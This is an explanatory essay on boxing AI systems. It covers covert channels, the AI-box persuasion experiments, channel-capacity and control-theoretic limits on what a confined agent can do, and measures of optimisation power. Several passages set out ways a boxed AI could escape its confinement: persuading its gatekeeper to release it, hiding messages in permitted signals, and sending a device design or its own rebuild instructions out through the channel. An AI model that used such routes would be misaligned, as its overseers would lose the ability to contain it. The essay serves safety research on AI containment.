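# Boxing AI systems: restricted output channels and the separation of intelligence from action

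## What it means to box an agent

A boxed AI system is a computer program that can affect the world only through a fixed channel of signals. The standard example is a program on an isolated computer that can only type answers to questions. It has no network connection, robot arm or control over any other machine. AI safety researchers have proposed boxing as a way to benefit from a very capable system's thinking without giving it the power to act. Whether boxing works depends on how much a system can do with typed answers alone, and on whether the ability to find good plans can be separated from the ability to carry them out.

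The human brain is in a somewhat similar position. Apart from controlling glands, it affects the world only by sending nerve signals to muscles. Everything a person deliberately does, whether surgery or signing a treaty, consists of muscle contractions, yet nobody thinks this makes the brain powerless. However, hands can move objects directly, which typed answers cannot, and a person can move many muscles at once while watching the result. The comparison therefore doesn't settle how much of human power comes from the mind and how much from the body. People whom paralysis has left with very little movement are the nearest thing to a test.

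An agent here is any system that takes in information and chooses its outputs according to the results it expects from them. People and chess programs are agents, but a thermostat is one only in a loose sense. The box is whatever cuts the agent off from its surroundings, such as walls, missing cables, software restrictions and rules for the staff. An input channel carries questions, data and other observations into the box. The output channel is the fixed set of signals that the agent may send and the rate at which it may send them. The receiver is the person, machine or institution outside the box that gets each signal and turns it into effects. The brain's first receiver is the rest of the body, while the typed-answer program's is an operator at a screen, followed by whatever organisation acts on the answers.

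A boxed agent is one whose builders intend it to affect the world only through a designated channel of signals. The definition refers to intent because boxes can be faulty. An oracle is an AI system whose only permitted action is to answer questions.

The definition allows the box to contain more than a program. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* (Armstrong, 2013) argues that an AI system could have a body inside its box and still deal with the outside world only through questions. The paper is replying to people who hold that intelligence requires a body and would conclude that a boxed intelligence is impossible. The boundary of the box is also a choice. If it includes the operator as well as the program, the combined system can act through the operator's hands, telephone and probably bank account.

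### Leaks and permitted signals

Arguments about boxing often confuse two questions. The first is whether the box leaks, meaning that the agent influences the outside world other than through its designated channel. The second is what the agent can bring about through that channel. Better engineering helps prevent leaks, but it doesn't stop an operator from reading a typed answer, believing it and building the machine it describes. The agent could even escape without a leak by typing an argument that persuades the operator to plug in a network cable, because all of its influence up to that point would have passed through the designated channel.

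The older literature is about leaks, and it began with ordinary software. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, the computer scientist Butler Lampson (1973) considered how a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data can be sure that it will not pass the data to the program's owner. He listed several ways it might. The program could store the data and hand it over when its owner next called it. It could write the data to a file, or encode it in the bill for its services, which the owner has to see. It could also vary how heavily it loaded the machine, so that another program running at the same time could read a message in the machine's changing performance. Lampson called routes of this last kind, which were not intended to carry information, "covert channels".

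Lampson considered stopping all these leaks by forbidding a confined program to keep memory between calls or to call any other program. He dismissed this rule as impractical because even routine requests to the operating system can carry a message. His more workable proposal was to let the customer determine everything the program puts into the bill and the covert channels, with the operating system enforcing the customer's specification, by slowing the program down if necessary. This requires finding the channels first, and Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could identify every one in a system of even moderate complexity, which is still a good reason not to assume that a box is leakproof.

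In Lampson's problem, the adversary is the program's owner, who waits outside and can decode its messages, so the program itself need not be intelligent. A boxed AI system may have no such accomplice and would have to turn its receiver into one. Lampson also uses the word "leak" differently. He counts a message hidden in the bill as a leak, although the bill is a legitimate channel. Under the definition above, a message hidden in a permitted signal is not a leak but part of what the agent can do through its channel.

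In 2002, the discussion of boxing came to centre on the person who receives the AI's messages. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, had repeatedly heard the suggestion that an AI system could be kept in sealed hardware, with a single line to its programmers, until they were convinced it was safe. He thought a system much more intelligent than a human would persuade them to release it, however secure the hardware was. Yudkowsky (2002), in *AI-Box Experiments*, announced on a mailing list that he had begun to test this claim. He played the AI over a private chat channel, and someone who doubted him played the gatekeeper. They talked for at least two hours, and if the gatekeeper had not agreed to release him by the end, Yudkowsky paid $10 in the first test and $20 in the second.

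Armstrong gives the final score as three releases in five attempts. That is striking for a human using only text, but it is weak evidence, and Yudkowsky calls the results strictly anecdotal. Both sides agreed to keep the conversations secret, so nobody else can examine which arguments worked or judge whether they would have worked on a gatekeeper with more than $10 at stake. Yudkowsky's policy was also to play only against people who advocated boxing and said they could not imagine being persuaded, so they may have been unusually hard to persuade or unusually bad at imagining how it could happen.

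In the AI-box experiment, Yudkowsky won only if the gatekeeper voluntarily let him out. A gatekeeper did not lose by accepting a complex blueprint for a manufacturing device, even though this would give a real AI system an obvious way to escape. The experiment therefore tests whether an agent can persuade someone to release it, but not how much it could accomplish while still boxed. An agent whose advice people follow may have little need to leave.

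In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers discussed how to contain a "singularity", a hypothetical runaway growth of machine intelligence in which each generation of systems designs a better one. He suggested that people should first create such systems inside simulated worlds, where they could act freely without affecting ours. He called the ideal version, from which nothing at all gets out, a leakproof singularity, but argued that it is impossible, or at least pointless. A system that is useful or interesting to people must have some effect on them. They must at least observe it, and whatever they observe has already left the simulated world.

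Chalmers also wanted to limit what goes into the box, as well as what comes out. A system that has read human texts can model human psychology, and might then behave, under observation, in just the way that would lead the observers to release it. He expected even these limits to fail against a system far beyond human intelligence, but thought boxing worthwhile for early systems because it is almost certainly safer than giving them bodies in the physical world. Yampolskiy (2011), a computer scientist, took up the challenge in *Leakproofing the singularity*. He tried to define the confinement problem for AI formally and proposed a protocol for a more secure environment, but claimed only that the protocol might delay harm from AI.

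If some output is unavoidable, one can still choose its form. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examines the form most people would choose first, an oracle, which is an AI system that acts in the world only by answering questions. The paper reviews methods its owners might use to control it and concludes that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted system but remains potentially dangerous. Armstrong's companion paper goes further and calls oracles "strictly safer" than general AI systems. That seems right if the system and the receivers of its output stay the same, since removing outputs cannot add to what the system can do. But people might connect a boxed system to more important decisions because they trust the box, which would complicate the comparison.

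Leading AI systems in 2026 usually work with software tools and network access, which is close to the opposite of boxing. *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (Associated Press, 2026) recounts that OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed cases of agents acting outside the limits of their tests. Industry critics blame many of these events on lapses in the companies' own security. If the critics are right, those events are evidence about leaks, but little evidence of what an agent could do through a narrow channel if the box held.

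### How much a channel can carry

From here on, we assume that the box does not leak, so all of the agent's influence goes through its output channel. The amount of information the channel carries can be measured in bits, a unit from information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948. A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely alternatives. A choice among N equally likely alternatives takes log₂ N bits, so ten bits pick out one of 1,024. An answer of 100 characters, from a keyboard with 32 symbols, can carry up to 500 bits. Armstrong considers an oracle that may reply only "yes", "no" or "undetermined"; each reply carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

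These figures suppose that the receiver reads every signal correctly. Suppose instead that the agent can only light a lamp, green for yes and red for no, and that the operator misreads the colour one time in ten, whichever colour it is. If the agent uses both colours equally often, the operator starts with one full bit of uncertainty about each signal. After seeing green, the operator can be 90% sure that the agent sent green. The uncertainty that remains is

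H(0.1) = −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.47 bit,

so each flash of the lamp has told the operator 1 − 0.47, or about 0.53 bit. It may seem odd that an error rate of one in ten costs nearly half of the information. The reason is that the operator does not know which readings are the wrong ones.

The quantity 0.53 is the mutual information between the signal sent and the signal received. If X stands for what the agent sends and Y for what the receiver reads, the definition is

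I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y),

where H(X) is the receiver's uncertainty about X beforehand and H(X | Y) is the average uncertainty left after reading Y. Mutual information depends on how the agent uses the lamp as well as on the lamp. An agent that sent green nine times out of ten would convey only about 0.21 bit per flash, because the operator could mostly guess the colour without looking. Channel capacity is the largest mutual information that any pattern of use can achieve:

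C = max I(X; Y), taken over all the ways of distributing X.

This lamp's capacity is 0.53 bit per use, reached when both colours are equally frequent. If the operator misread the lamp half of the time, the capacity would be zero. If the operator misread it every time, the capacity would be a full bit again, since anyone who knew this could swap the colours.

Capacity is also the limit on how fast the agent can send information almost without error. The agent can reduce errors by repeating itself. If it sends each colour three times and the operator goes with the majority, the error rate falls from 10% to 2.8%, but each answer then uses the lamp three times. Shannon proved that better codes, spread over long runs of signals, can make errors as rare as one likes at any rate below the capacity, and that no code can do this at a higher rate. A thousand flashes of the unreliable lamp can therefore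 carry close to 530 bits almost without error, provided that the receiver knows the code.

Noise therefore slows a message down without stopping it. Lampson relied on this when he warned that programs can signal through their load on a machine, since a suitable code will get the data through however faint the effect, as long as it is not zero. Anyone who wants to cap what an agent can transmit has to limit the number of signals as well as the capacity of each. If the agent can choose when to light the lamp, a long pause and a short pause are different signals, so the designer must either fix the timing or count it as part of the channel. A refusal to answer is also a signal, and the designer must either rule it out or count it too. Lampson thought that restricting the form of a bill could cut its hidden content to a few bits or tens of bits, but that getting to zero would take much more drastic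 measures.

Capacity is an upper limit, and the amount of information actually sent may be far below it. An oracle that truthfully gives answers its operator already knew conveys no information, however long the answers are. The limit is useful to anyone designing a box because it holds for every possible sender. A brilliant agent can send at most 0.53 bit per flash through the lamp, the same as a dull one, though it may choose far better what to send. Capacity also doesn't depend on what the receiver does next. A green light carries at most one bit, whether it is the signal to put the kettle on or to start a war.

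## How many outcomes a limited channel can choose between

Channel capacity limits how much a receiver can learn from a boxed agent. What the agent can bring about also depends on what happens outside after each signal. Suppose that the agent advises the keeper of a reservoir. Each evening it sends one of three signals, and the keeper opens the gate fully, opens it halfway or shuts it, as the signal directs. The agent does not know whether the night will be dry or wet. By morning the water stands at one of four levels:

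| Signal | Dry night | Wet night |
|---|---|---|
| Open | low | normal |
| Half-open | normal | high |
| Shut | high | flood |

Decision theorists often draw such tables, with a row for each action, a column for each state of the environment and the outcome where the two meet. Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute), built a theory of agency on them. In *Cartesian Frames* (2020), he defines a frame as a set A of choices open to the agent, a set E of possible environments, and a function that gives an outcome for each pair. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in a later paper also titled *Cartesian Frames*, explain that the frames are "Cartesian" because each one formally separates the agent from its environment, as a box is meant to do physically.

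### What an agent can ensure

An agent can ensure a set of outcomes S if at least one row of its table lies entirely inside S. In symbols, S is ensurable if

there is an a in A such that, for every e in E, the outcome of (a, e) is in S.

The agent's option set contains every set of outcomes that it can ensure. The reservoir agent can ensure that the water ends up low or normal by signalling "open", normal or high by signalling "half-open", and high or flood by signalling "shut". An agent that can ensure one set can also ensure any larger set that contains it, so an agent that can ensure "low or normal" can also ensure "no flood". But no signal ensures a normal level, because each signal allows at least one other level.

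Garrabrant also says that an agent can prevent S if some row lies entirely outside S, and that it controls S if it can both ensure and prevent S. The reservoir agent controls whether the water ends up above normal, because "shut" guarantees this and "open" rules it out. The agent can prevent a flood but cannot ensure one, because on a dry night even a shut gate only brings the water to "high".

These definitions are demanding. In one of Garrabrant's examples, the possible environments include one where a meteor strikes before the agent is born. Including it means the agent controls nothing, because none of its choices can prevent the meteor. Something similar happens to the reservoir agent if we add two columns to the table, one for each kind of weather, in which the keeper ignores every signal and shuts the gate. Every row then contains both "high" and "flood", so the agent can no longer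 prevent a flood. Any claim about what a boxed agent can ensure therefore depends on an assumption about how its receiver will behave, and that assumption may matter more than the number of signals.

Now suppose that the keeper always obeys but the channel has only two signals, "release" and "shut". "Release" replaces both "open" and "half-open", and the keeper decides how far to open the gate. That decision now belongs to the environment:

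| Signal | Dry, keeper opens fully | Dry, keeper opens halfway | Wet, keeper opens fully | Wet, keeper opens halfway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | low | normal | normal | high |
| Shut | high | high | flood | flood |

The agent can still ensure "no flood" and "high or flood", but no longer "low or normal" or "normal or high". It has also lost control over whether the water ends up above normal, because "release" may leave it high. Garrabrant's *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* gives the general rule that adding choices for the agent or removing possible environments never shrinks what the agent can ensure. Merging two signals instead leaves the agent fewer choices, and the receiver's interpretation adds possible environments.

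A wider input channel can make up for some of this. In Garrabrant's simplest example, a person must decide whether to carry an umbrella. Without seeing the weather, the person has two options, to carry it or not. Seeing the weather first adds two more, "carry it only if it rains" and "carry it only if it is sunny". If the reservoir agent with three signals sees an accurate forecast each evening, it can signal "half-open" before a dry night and "open" before a wet one. This ensures a normal level, which no single signal could do. Even the agent with two signals can again ensure "normal or high" by signalling "shut" before a dry night and "release" before a wet one.

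However, Garrabrant proves that no agent can both observe and control the same fact, as long as the frame has at least one possible environment. If the reservoir agent could see in advance whether the water would end up above normal, it could choose to make the opposite happen, which is a contradiction. It can condition its choice on the weather because its signals do not change the weather.

### Sequences and policies

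A box that allows only one signal ever is unusual, so the count has to cover repeated use. If each use of the channel offers 2^b different signals, it carries b bits, and n uses offer

2^b × 2^b × … × 2^b = 2^(nb)

different sequences. Three yes/no signals give eight sequences. Noise lowers the number that the receiver can tell apart. With the unreliable lamp described earlier, a thousand flashes give roughly 2^530 distinguishable messages instead of 2^1000.

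An agent that observes the outside between signals chooses a policy, a rule specifying which signal to send after each possible history of observations. Suppose it sends three yes/no signals and sees one bit after the first and another after the second. Its policy includes one binary choice for the first signal, two for the second (one for each value of the first bit), and four for the third (one for each possible pair of bits). That makes 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 binary choices, so there are 2^7 = 128 possible policies.

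The number of policies grows extremely fast, reaching 2^(2^n − 1) for n yes/no signals with one observed bit between each signal and the next. Ten signals give 1,024 sequences but 2^1023 policies. In any one run of the three-signal example, only three of the seven choices take effect, and the receiver still gets one of the same eight sequences, so feedback does not let the agent say more. If the observed bits are fixed in advance, sixteen policies produce each sequence. The extra policies let the agent fit its signals to circumstances it could not foresee.

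In a Cartesian frame, the rows can stand for whole policies and the outcomes for whole histories. The number of rows is only an upper limit on the number of real options. Garrabrant and colleagues treat two rows with identical entries as a single act, since choosing between them makes no difference. If a keeper files every message unread, the agent has only one real option, however many messages it can send, because none of them changes the outcome.

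The number of rows that coincide also depends on how finely the table describes the world. In one of their examples, a coarse description records only whether Amy has a sandwich or spaghetti for lunch, while a finer one also records the colour of her socks. Rows that differ only in sock colour count as the same act under the coarse description. To count a boxed agent's options, we must therefore first decide which differences matter. A safety engineer would probably use a coarse description that distinguishes catastrophes from ordinary outcomes.

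### Empowerment

Ensuring is all or nothing. An agent that can bring about an outcome 999 times out of 1,000 cannot ensure it, and gets no credit for the near-certainty. A different measure, empowerment, takes probabilities into account. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced it in 2005 by treating the world as a communication channel from an agent's actions to its own later observations. As *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) formulates it, the n-step empowerment of an agent at time t is

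max I(Aⁿ; S_(t+n)), taken over all the ways of distributing Aⁿ,

where Aⁿ is a sequence of n actions and S_(t+n) is what the agent's sensors register after the last of them. The quantity I is the mutual information from the previous section, so empowerment is a channel capacity. The maximum describes what the agent could do. An agent that always sends the same signal can have high empowerment and never use it.

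If the agent gets no feedback while it acts, its empowerment through a channel of b bits cannot exceed nb bits. The proof takes one line:

I(Aⁿ; S_(t+n)) = H(Aⁿ) − H(Aⁿ | S_(t+n)) ≤ H(Aⁿ) ≤ log₂ 2^(nb) = nb.

The first inequality holds because uncertainty is never negative. The second holds because a choice among 2^(nb) sequences is most uncertain when all are equally likely.

Suppose that in the original reservoir, with three signals, dry and wet nights are equally likely, and the agent has no forecast but sees the level in the morning. Each signal leads to one of two equally likely levels, so one bit of uncertainty remains whichever signal the agent sends. There are four possible levels, so the total uncertainty is at most two bits. The agent's empowerment is therefore at most 2 − 1 = 1 bit, which it reaches by signalling "open" half of the time and "shut" the other half. If it knows the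 weather before it signals, the three signals lead to three different levels in either case, and its empowerment rises by about 0.58 bit to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, the maximum for a choice of three signals.

"Half-open" does not increase the one-bit maximum here, but it is the only signal that ensures "normal or high". The two measures therefore measure different things, and a designer who removed the signal because it had no effect on empowerment would still take away the agent's ability to ensure that outcome.

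*Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the subject, describes empowerment as measuring both an agent's influence and how much of that influence the agent can perceive. If a robot pushes a box but has no sensor for the box's position, moving the box doesn't add to its empowerment. This suits a robot deciding what to do next, but it can mislead someone assessing a boxed system. If the keeper never reports the water level, the reservoir agent's empowerment is zero, even though the valley can still flood. For safety, S should stand for the state of the outside world instead of the agent's own readings. The limit of nb bits is the same either way, since the proof uses only the number of signals.

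Feedback complicates the definition of empowerment because later actions can depend on earlier observations. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) recounts how Philippe Capdepuy extended empowerment to this case in 2011 by using directed information. Directed information adds up what each new observation reveals about the agent's actions so far, given the earlier observations. It counts only the agent's influence on the world, not information the agent picks up from the world and sends back. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) uses a form of this measure and gives its limit as T log₂ |A| bits, where T is the number of steps and |A| is the number of actions available at each. For a channel of b bits used n times, the limit is again nb bits, so feedback does not raise it, even though feedback can greatly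 increase the number of policies.

### Holding something steady

Much useful work consists of keeping an outcome the same whatever happens, as a pilot or a nurse does. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby studied the limits of this kind of control in the 1950s. He considered a regulator that must protect something from outside disturbances using a limited number of responses.

Suppose that a machine can develop eight different faults and that, for any given repair, each fault leads to a different result. If the agent can order only two repairs, at least one of them has to serve four or more faults, which then lead to four or more different results. In general, D disturbances and R responses leave at least D/R outcomes. Measured in bits, this becomes

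log₂ (outcomes) ≥ log₂ D − log₂ R.

Under Ashby's law of requisite variety, the agent needs at least eight repairs to choose from, or three bits of choice, to bring all eight faults to the same result. This is only a minimum, since eight badly chosen repairs may fix nothing.

The law assumes that, for any fixed response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. *What is a Systems Approach?* (2008) observes that much of the law's result follows from this way of counting, and that the law applies only to real cases that satisfy the assumption. Real cases often do not. An article called *The Law of Requisite Variety* describes a bacterium that can only increase or decrease its random movement, yet finds food and avoids poisons in quite a complex environment. Moving somewhere else is the right response to many different dangers. The environment can also absorb disturbances without any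 response, as a very deep reservoir would absorb a night of rain. If each response brings k disturbances to the same outcome, the minimum number of outcomes falls to D/(kR) and the agent needs log₂ k fewer bits, so a narrow channel restricts it less in such an environment.

Ashby's law counts disturbances without considering how quickly they grow. The data-rate theorem, from control theory, accounts for this growth in quantities whose errors grow by themselves. Girish Nair and Robin Evans proved one version of it, and Sekhar Tatikonda and Sanjoy Mitter another. Take a large fermentation tank in which extra warmth speeds up the fermentation, which then produces more warmth. If nobody intervenes, any departure from the right temperature is multiplied each day by a factor *a*, which is greater than 1. The boxed agent can read the thermometer and sends the keeper one yes/no message a day. The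 keeper can't read the thermometer but can heat or cool the tank by any amount.

Suppose a = 1.5 and the keeper knows only that the temperature is somewhere in a range 8 degrees wide. The agent tells the keeper whether the temperature is in the upper or lower half, which leaves a range of 4 degrees. The keeper heats or cools the tank to put the middle of this range on target. By the next day the error has grown, and the range is 6 degrees wide. The next message halves it to 3, and it grows to 4.5. The range shrinks by a quarter each day, so the keeper gets steadily closer to the right temperature.

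If a = 3, the range goes from 8 degrees to 4 and back up to 12, then to 6 and up to 18. The agent sees the temperature perfectly and chooses the most useful message every time, but it still loses. A message of b bits can divide the range into at most 2^b parts, so holding the tank steady requires 2^b > a, or

b > log₂ a.

One bit a day is enough only if the error grows by a factor of less than two each day. If the error exactly doubles, the range stays the same until a disturbance widens it. Even below this limit, unpredictable weather keeps the range from shrinking to zero. If the weather widens it by a degree each day and a = 1.5, the range settles at 4 degrees. If a = 1.9, it settles at 20 degrees, which may be wide enough to spoil the beer.

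When several quantities can run out of control, their growth factors multiply. *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014) reports that the critical rate depends only on this product, which leaves out quantities whose errors die away by themselves. Two tanks with factors of 1.5 and 1.2 have a product of 1.8, so one bit a day can steady both, at least in theory. If the second factor is 1.4, the product is 2.1 and no scheme will work at that rate. *Event-Triggered Stabilization of Linear Systems Under Bounded Bit Rates* (2014) derives such a limit from the volume of the set of the system's possible states. The volume grows with the product, and each bit can at best halve it. The paper also notes that unknown disturbances and delays can only increase the number of bits required.

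A noisy channel is harder to use for control than for sending a file. Shannon's codes need a long run of signals, and the tank may overheat before the run is complete. *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* therefore uses a stricter measure than ordinary capacity, which requires the receiver's errors about earlier signals to become rare fast enough as later ones arrive. The simple form of the theorem applies only to linear systems, in which doubling the error doubles its effect. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) explains that, in nonlinear systems, staying near a point, staying within a region and recovering from anywhere are fundamentally different problems. Most of what people would want a powerful AI system to influence, such as an economy or an epidemic, is nonlinear, so the theorem is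 at best a guide in those cases.

A channel that carries one yes/no message a day can produce 2^365 possible sequences in a year, or about 10^110, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Yet an agent could not use it to balance a small weight on top of a light rod a metre long. A slight lean grows about 23-fold each second, so keeping the rod upright takes about 4.5 bits per second, or around 390,000 a day. Such a channel would therefore do little to stop an agent that works through long-term advice, but it would stop the same agent from flying a plane, which requires fast corrections.

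### Large effects and controllers outside the box

All these bounds count the outcomes a program can choose between, but they don't measure how much the differences between those outcomes matter. A program that can switch each of 1,000 lamps on a display panel has 1,000 bits of influence at every step. A program that can only leave a city's electricity on or cut it off has one bit, yet almost anyone would think it more important to box the second program. *An Information-Theoretic Formalism for Multiscale Structure in Complex Systems* (2014) identifies this gap in Ashby's law, which has no concept of scale and treats every state as equally different from every other. The paper argues that one must consider the scale at which information applies. For a boxed agent, that scale depends largely on who or what receives its output.

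The bounds on regulation have another gap, which is more serious for anyone who relies on a slow channel. They assume that every correction has to pass through the channel, but an agent can instead send a description of a machine that makes the corrections itself.

The rule for balancing the rod, for example, is to push the base in the direction of the lean, by an amount that depends on how far the rod leans and how fast it is falling. With suitable numbers filled in, the rule might fit into 100 typed characters, or at most 500 bits on the 32-symbol keyboard described earlier. The agent could send it in 500 days at one bit a day. If the receiver then builds a device with a sensor, a motor and this rule, the rod stays up and the agent need never send another signal. The data-rate theorem still holds, but the 4.5 bits per second that the rod needs now travel along a wire from the sensor to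 the motor instead of through the box.

Ashby's work already contained this distinction. *What is a Systems Approach?* presents it as one between a controller, which decides on the outcome, and a regulator, which obeys the controller and deals with the disturbances. The controller's messages need only be long enough to specify the target, however many disturbances the regulator has to handle. A boxed agent with a slow channel is weak if it has to act as the regulator, but if it can get somebody to build a regulator, it only has to send a controller's messages.

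In the reservoir example, the agent could have a fourth signal that tells the keeper to install a rain gauge that opens the gate fully on wet nights and halfway on dry ones. The table's new row would have "normal" in both columns. The agent could then ensure a normal level without seeing a forecast, which none of the other three signals allows. By sending the fourth signal, the agent moves the part of its policy that responds to observations out of the box and into the world.

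With 500 bits, the agent can still choose among at most 2^500 devices, and it cannot adjust the device later without sending more bits. It also has to foresee the conditions in which the device will work, unless the device can learn. But if the bits describe a program that learns and plans, the limits on the agent's channel do not limit how fast that program can act.

Limiting how much an AI system can send can still offer some protection. A system stored in a 100-gigabyte file would need more than two billion years to copy itself out at one bit a day, and about 3,000 years at one 500-bit answer a minute. But a much shorter message might be enough if it told the receiver how to assemble a similar system from parts already available outside.

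## How much a few bits can steer

A short message can have a large effect if the right machinery is waiting for it. Working out how much of that effect the sender brought about requires a measure of steering. Option sets and empowerment describe what an agent could choose between, but they do not register whether the result is one the agent wanted. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky proposed a measure that does. It needs a ranking of outcomes from worst to best by the agent's own preferences, and a baseline, which gives the probability of each outcome if nothing were steering. The optimisation power behind an outcome x is then

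OP(x) = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x).

If all outcomes are equally likely in the baseline, this probability is the share of outcomes that are at least as good. For an agent that gets the second best of eight outcomes, the probability is two in eight, which is 2 bits. For the best outcome, it is one in eight, which is 3 bits.

The formula scores a single result, so luck can raise the score. An agent that picks at random among the eight outcomes averages about 1.09 bits, because it sometimes picks one ranked near the top. But the probability of scoring k bits or more by luck is at most 2^−k, or about one in a billion for 30 bits.

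The formula also leaves out how much better one outcome is than another. Yudkowsky imagines a switch that determines whether the world is saved or destroyed. If both settings are equally likely beforehand, setting it correctly takes one bit of optimisation power, the same as calling a coin toss correctly.

### One switch and two baselines

Suppose the contents of a room can be in any of 2,048 equally likely arrangements, exactly one of which is tidy. A robot in the room tidies it if the robot's switch is on and does nothing if the switch is off. A boxed agent controls the switch through a one-bit channel. The agent wants the room tidy, so it sends "on", and the robot tidies the room.

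Measured against random arrangements, the agent has hit a target of one in 2,048, so the score is log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits. Now keep the robot in the baseline and let a coin decide the switch. The room then ends up tidy with probability

1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2,048 ≈ 0.5002,

where the second term covers a room that was tidy already. The score falls to just under 1 bit. If the robot had been on a timer and would have started anyway, the score would be zero.

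All these calculations use the same signal, robot and tidy room, and differ only in their baseline. The random-arrangement baseline leaves out both the robot and the agent, while the coin-flip baseline leaves out only the agent's choice.

The channel's capacity limits how high an agent can score against random signals. Suppose the channel carries b bits per use, the agent uses it n times, and the agent can get a result at least as good as x in any circumstances. Then at least one of the 2^(nb) possible sequences works in each circumstance, and a random sender would succeed with probability at least 2^(−nb). The agent's score for x therefore cannot exceed nb bits, however much it knows. This limit does not apply to scores against random arrangements. In a room with 2^40 arrangements, the same one-bit signal would score 40 bits.

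Yudkowsky's wording suggests the larger figure. He describes the score as how surprised one would be by the result if there were no optimisation processes around, and a robot is the product of a great deal of optimisation. Armstrong criticised the measure for depending on how many outcomes the baseline includes. In an example he credits to Tim Tyler, an agent tries to print the smallest number it can, and prints 0. The agent scores about 33 bits if the printer can print any ten-digit number, and about 66 bits for the same easy decision if the printer can print twenty digits.

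Armstrong also asked what the baseline probabilities refer to. To say that the room had a one in 2,048 chance of being tidy without the agent, we have to match the tidy room that contains the agent's work with a tidy room in a world where the agent never existed. That is easy for a simple example like the room, but if an AI system has advised a government for ten years, it is unclear which world without the system would count as the same one. Armstrong did not mind that the score depends on an agent's circumstances. It gives an idiot king more optimisation power than a brilliant peasant, which he thought right for a measure of a system's actual power.

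*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) assumes a default distribution as its baseline but leaves the choice of that default open. The distribution may describe what would happen if the agent did nothing or if it took some default action. One reader replied with a case much like the switch, in which pressing one button produces the best possible world and pressing another produces a taco. If the baseline is all possible worlds, the first press scores vastly more, although both presses are equally easy. A default that makes tacos more likely in Berkeley than in a desert already contains a judgement of how hard each thing is to get. The reader concluded that finding the right default is essentially the whole problem.

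This criticism seems correct, but people can still use the measure to compare agents exactly once they agree on a baseline. A number of bits quoted without its baseline is almost meaningless.

Neither baseline measures how clever the agent had to be. Shane Legg, an AI researcher, pointed out in the discussion of Yudkowsky's *Optimization* (2008) that a tiny target in a huge space can be trivial to find if everything slopes towards it, and that a larger target in a smaller space can be practically impossible to find if the slopes lead elsewhere. Another reader objected that, if intelligence is the ability to shape the world, amputating a man's limbs would make him less intelligent. Yudkowsky answered that it makes him less powerful, and that someone who can still shape the world as they want without limbs must be very intelligent. By the same reasoning, narrowing an AI system's output channel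 reduces its power without making it less intelligent.

### Crediting the sender or the mechanism

In the switch example, adding the robot and setting its switch by a coin flip raises the chance of a tidy room from one in 2,048 to about one in two, a gain of 10 bits. The agent then raises the chance to certainty, which adds the eleventh bit. On this accounting, most of the steering was built into the robot before the agent sent anything.

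The result reverses if we assume that the switch is off and nobody else would ever touch it. Installing the robot then changes nothing by itself, and the agent's signal accounts for all 11 bits. Each calculation follows correctly from its own assumption about what would otherwise have happened to the switch, so we can't choose between them by arithmetic.

The best reason to credit the mechanism is that the signal does not specify which arrangement is tidy. Pressing the switch by accident would have the same result. A programmable robot, by contrast, accepts an 11-bit instruction and produces whichever of the 2,048 arrangements it specifies. The right instruction leaves the room just as tidy, but the agent has to work out the arrangement itself. Random instructions would almost never tidy the room, so an agent that sends the right one scores 11 bits even against a baseline of random signals.

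Yudkowsky makes a related point about Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov. Its programmers wrote it once, but the machine has to search for good moves in every game. People tend to be no more impressed by all the solutions a program finds than by the writing of the program. He also notes that building a nuclear power plant takes an economy and a history of science, although much of the extra effort comes at the end.

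On the other hand, the room would have stayed untidy without the signal, and we do not usually excuse someone for opening a floodgate because engineers built it. The sender also deserves more credit when there is more machinery to choose from. If the room had 1,024 unlabelled switches and only one started the robot, pressing the right one would score about 10 bits against a random press. Human society is full of such machinery, including factories, banks and courts. These respond to a great many people, and what one person gets from them depends largely on knowing which requests to make.

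A box designer is better off keeping both scores than choosing one. The score against random signals allows a fair comparison between agents that use the same channel. The difference between that score and the score with no mechanism indicates how much the receiver adds, an amount the designer can also change.

A reader of *Optimization* raised the same issue by imagining two identical computers locked underground on the Moon, only one of which has enough energy nearby to get out. Their programs are equally good, but only that computer is likely to affect anything.

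### What observation adds

An agent usually has to observe something before it can choose the right signal. Suppose a lamp is equally likely to be on or off, and the only control is a button that flips it. An agent that cannot see the lamp cannot change those odds. If the agent can see the lamp and presses the button only when the lamp is on, the lamp always ends up off, so the agent has removed one bit of uncertainty by observing one bit.

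Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), turned this exchange into a general limit. MIT News illustrated it at the time with a baseball batter who gets one more bit of information about the path of the ball. Let X be the state of a system before a controller acts on it, X′ its state afterwards and C the action the controller takes. The reduction in uncertainty is ΔH = H(X) − H(X′), and the bound is

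ΔH ≤ ΔH_open + I(X; C).

Here ΔH_open is the largest reduction a controller could achieve without observing anything (open-loop control). The mutual information I(X; C) measures how much the action depends on the state. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) gives the bound in this form for a single action with feedback.

The proof is short. Once we know which action the controller has chosen, our remaining uncertainty about the system averages H(X | C). Carrying out a given action is the same as blind control from that point, so it can remove at most ΔH_open:

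H(X′ | C) ≥ H(X | C) − ΔH_open.

Knowing C cannot increase our average uncertainty about X′, so H(X′) is at least as large as H(X′ | C). It follows that

H(X) − H(X′) ≤ H(X) − H(X | C) + ΔH_open = I(X; C) + ΔH_open.

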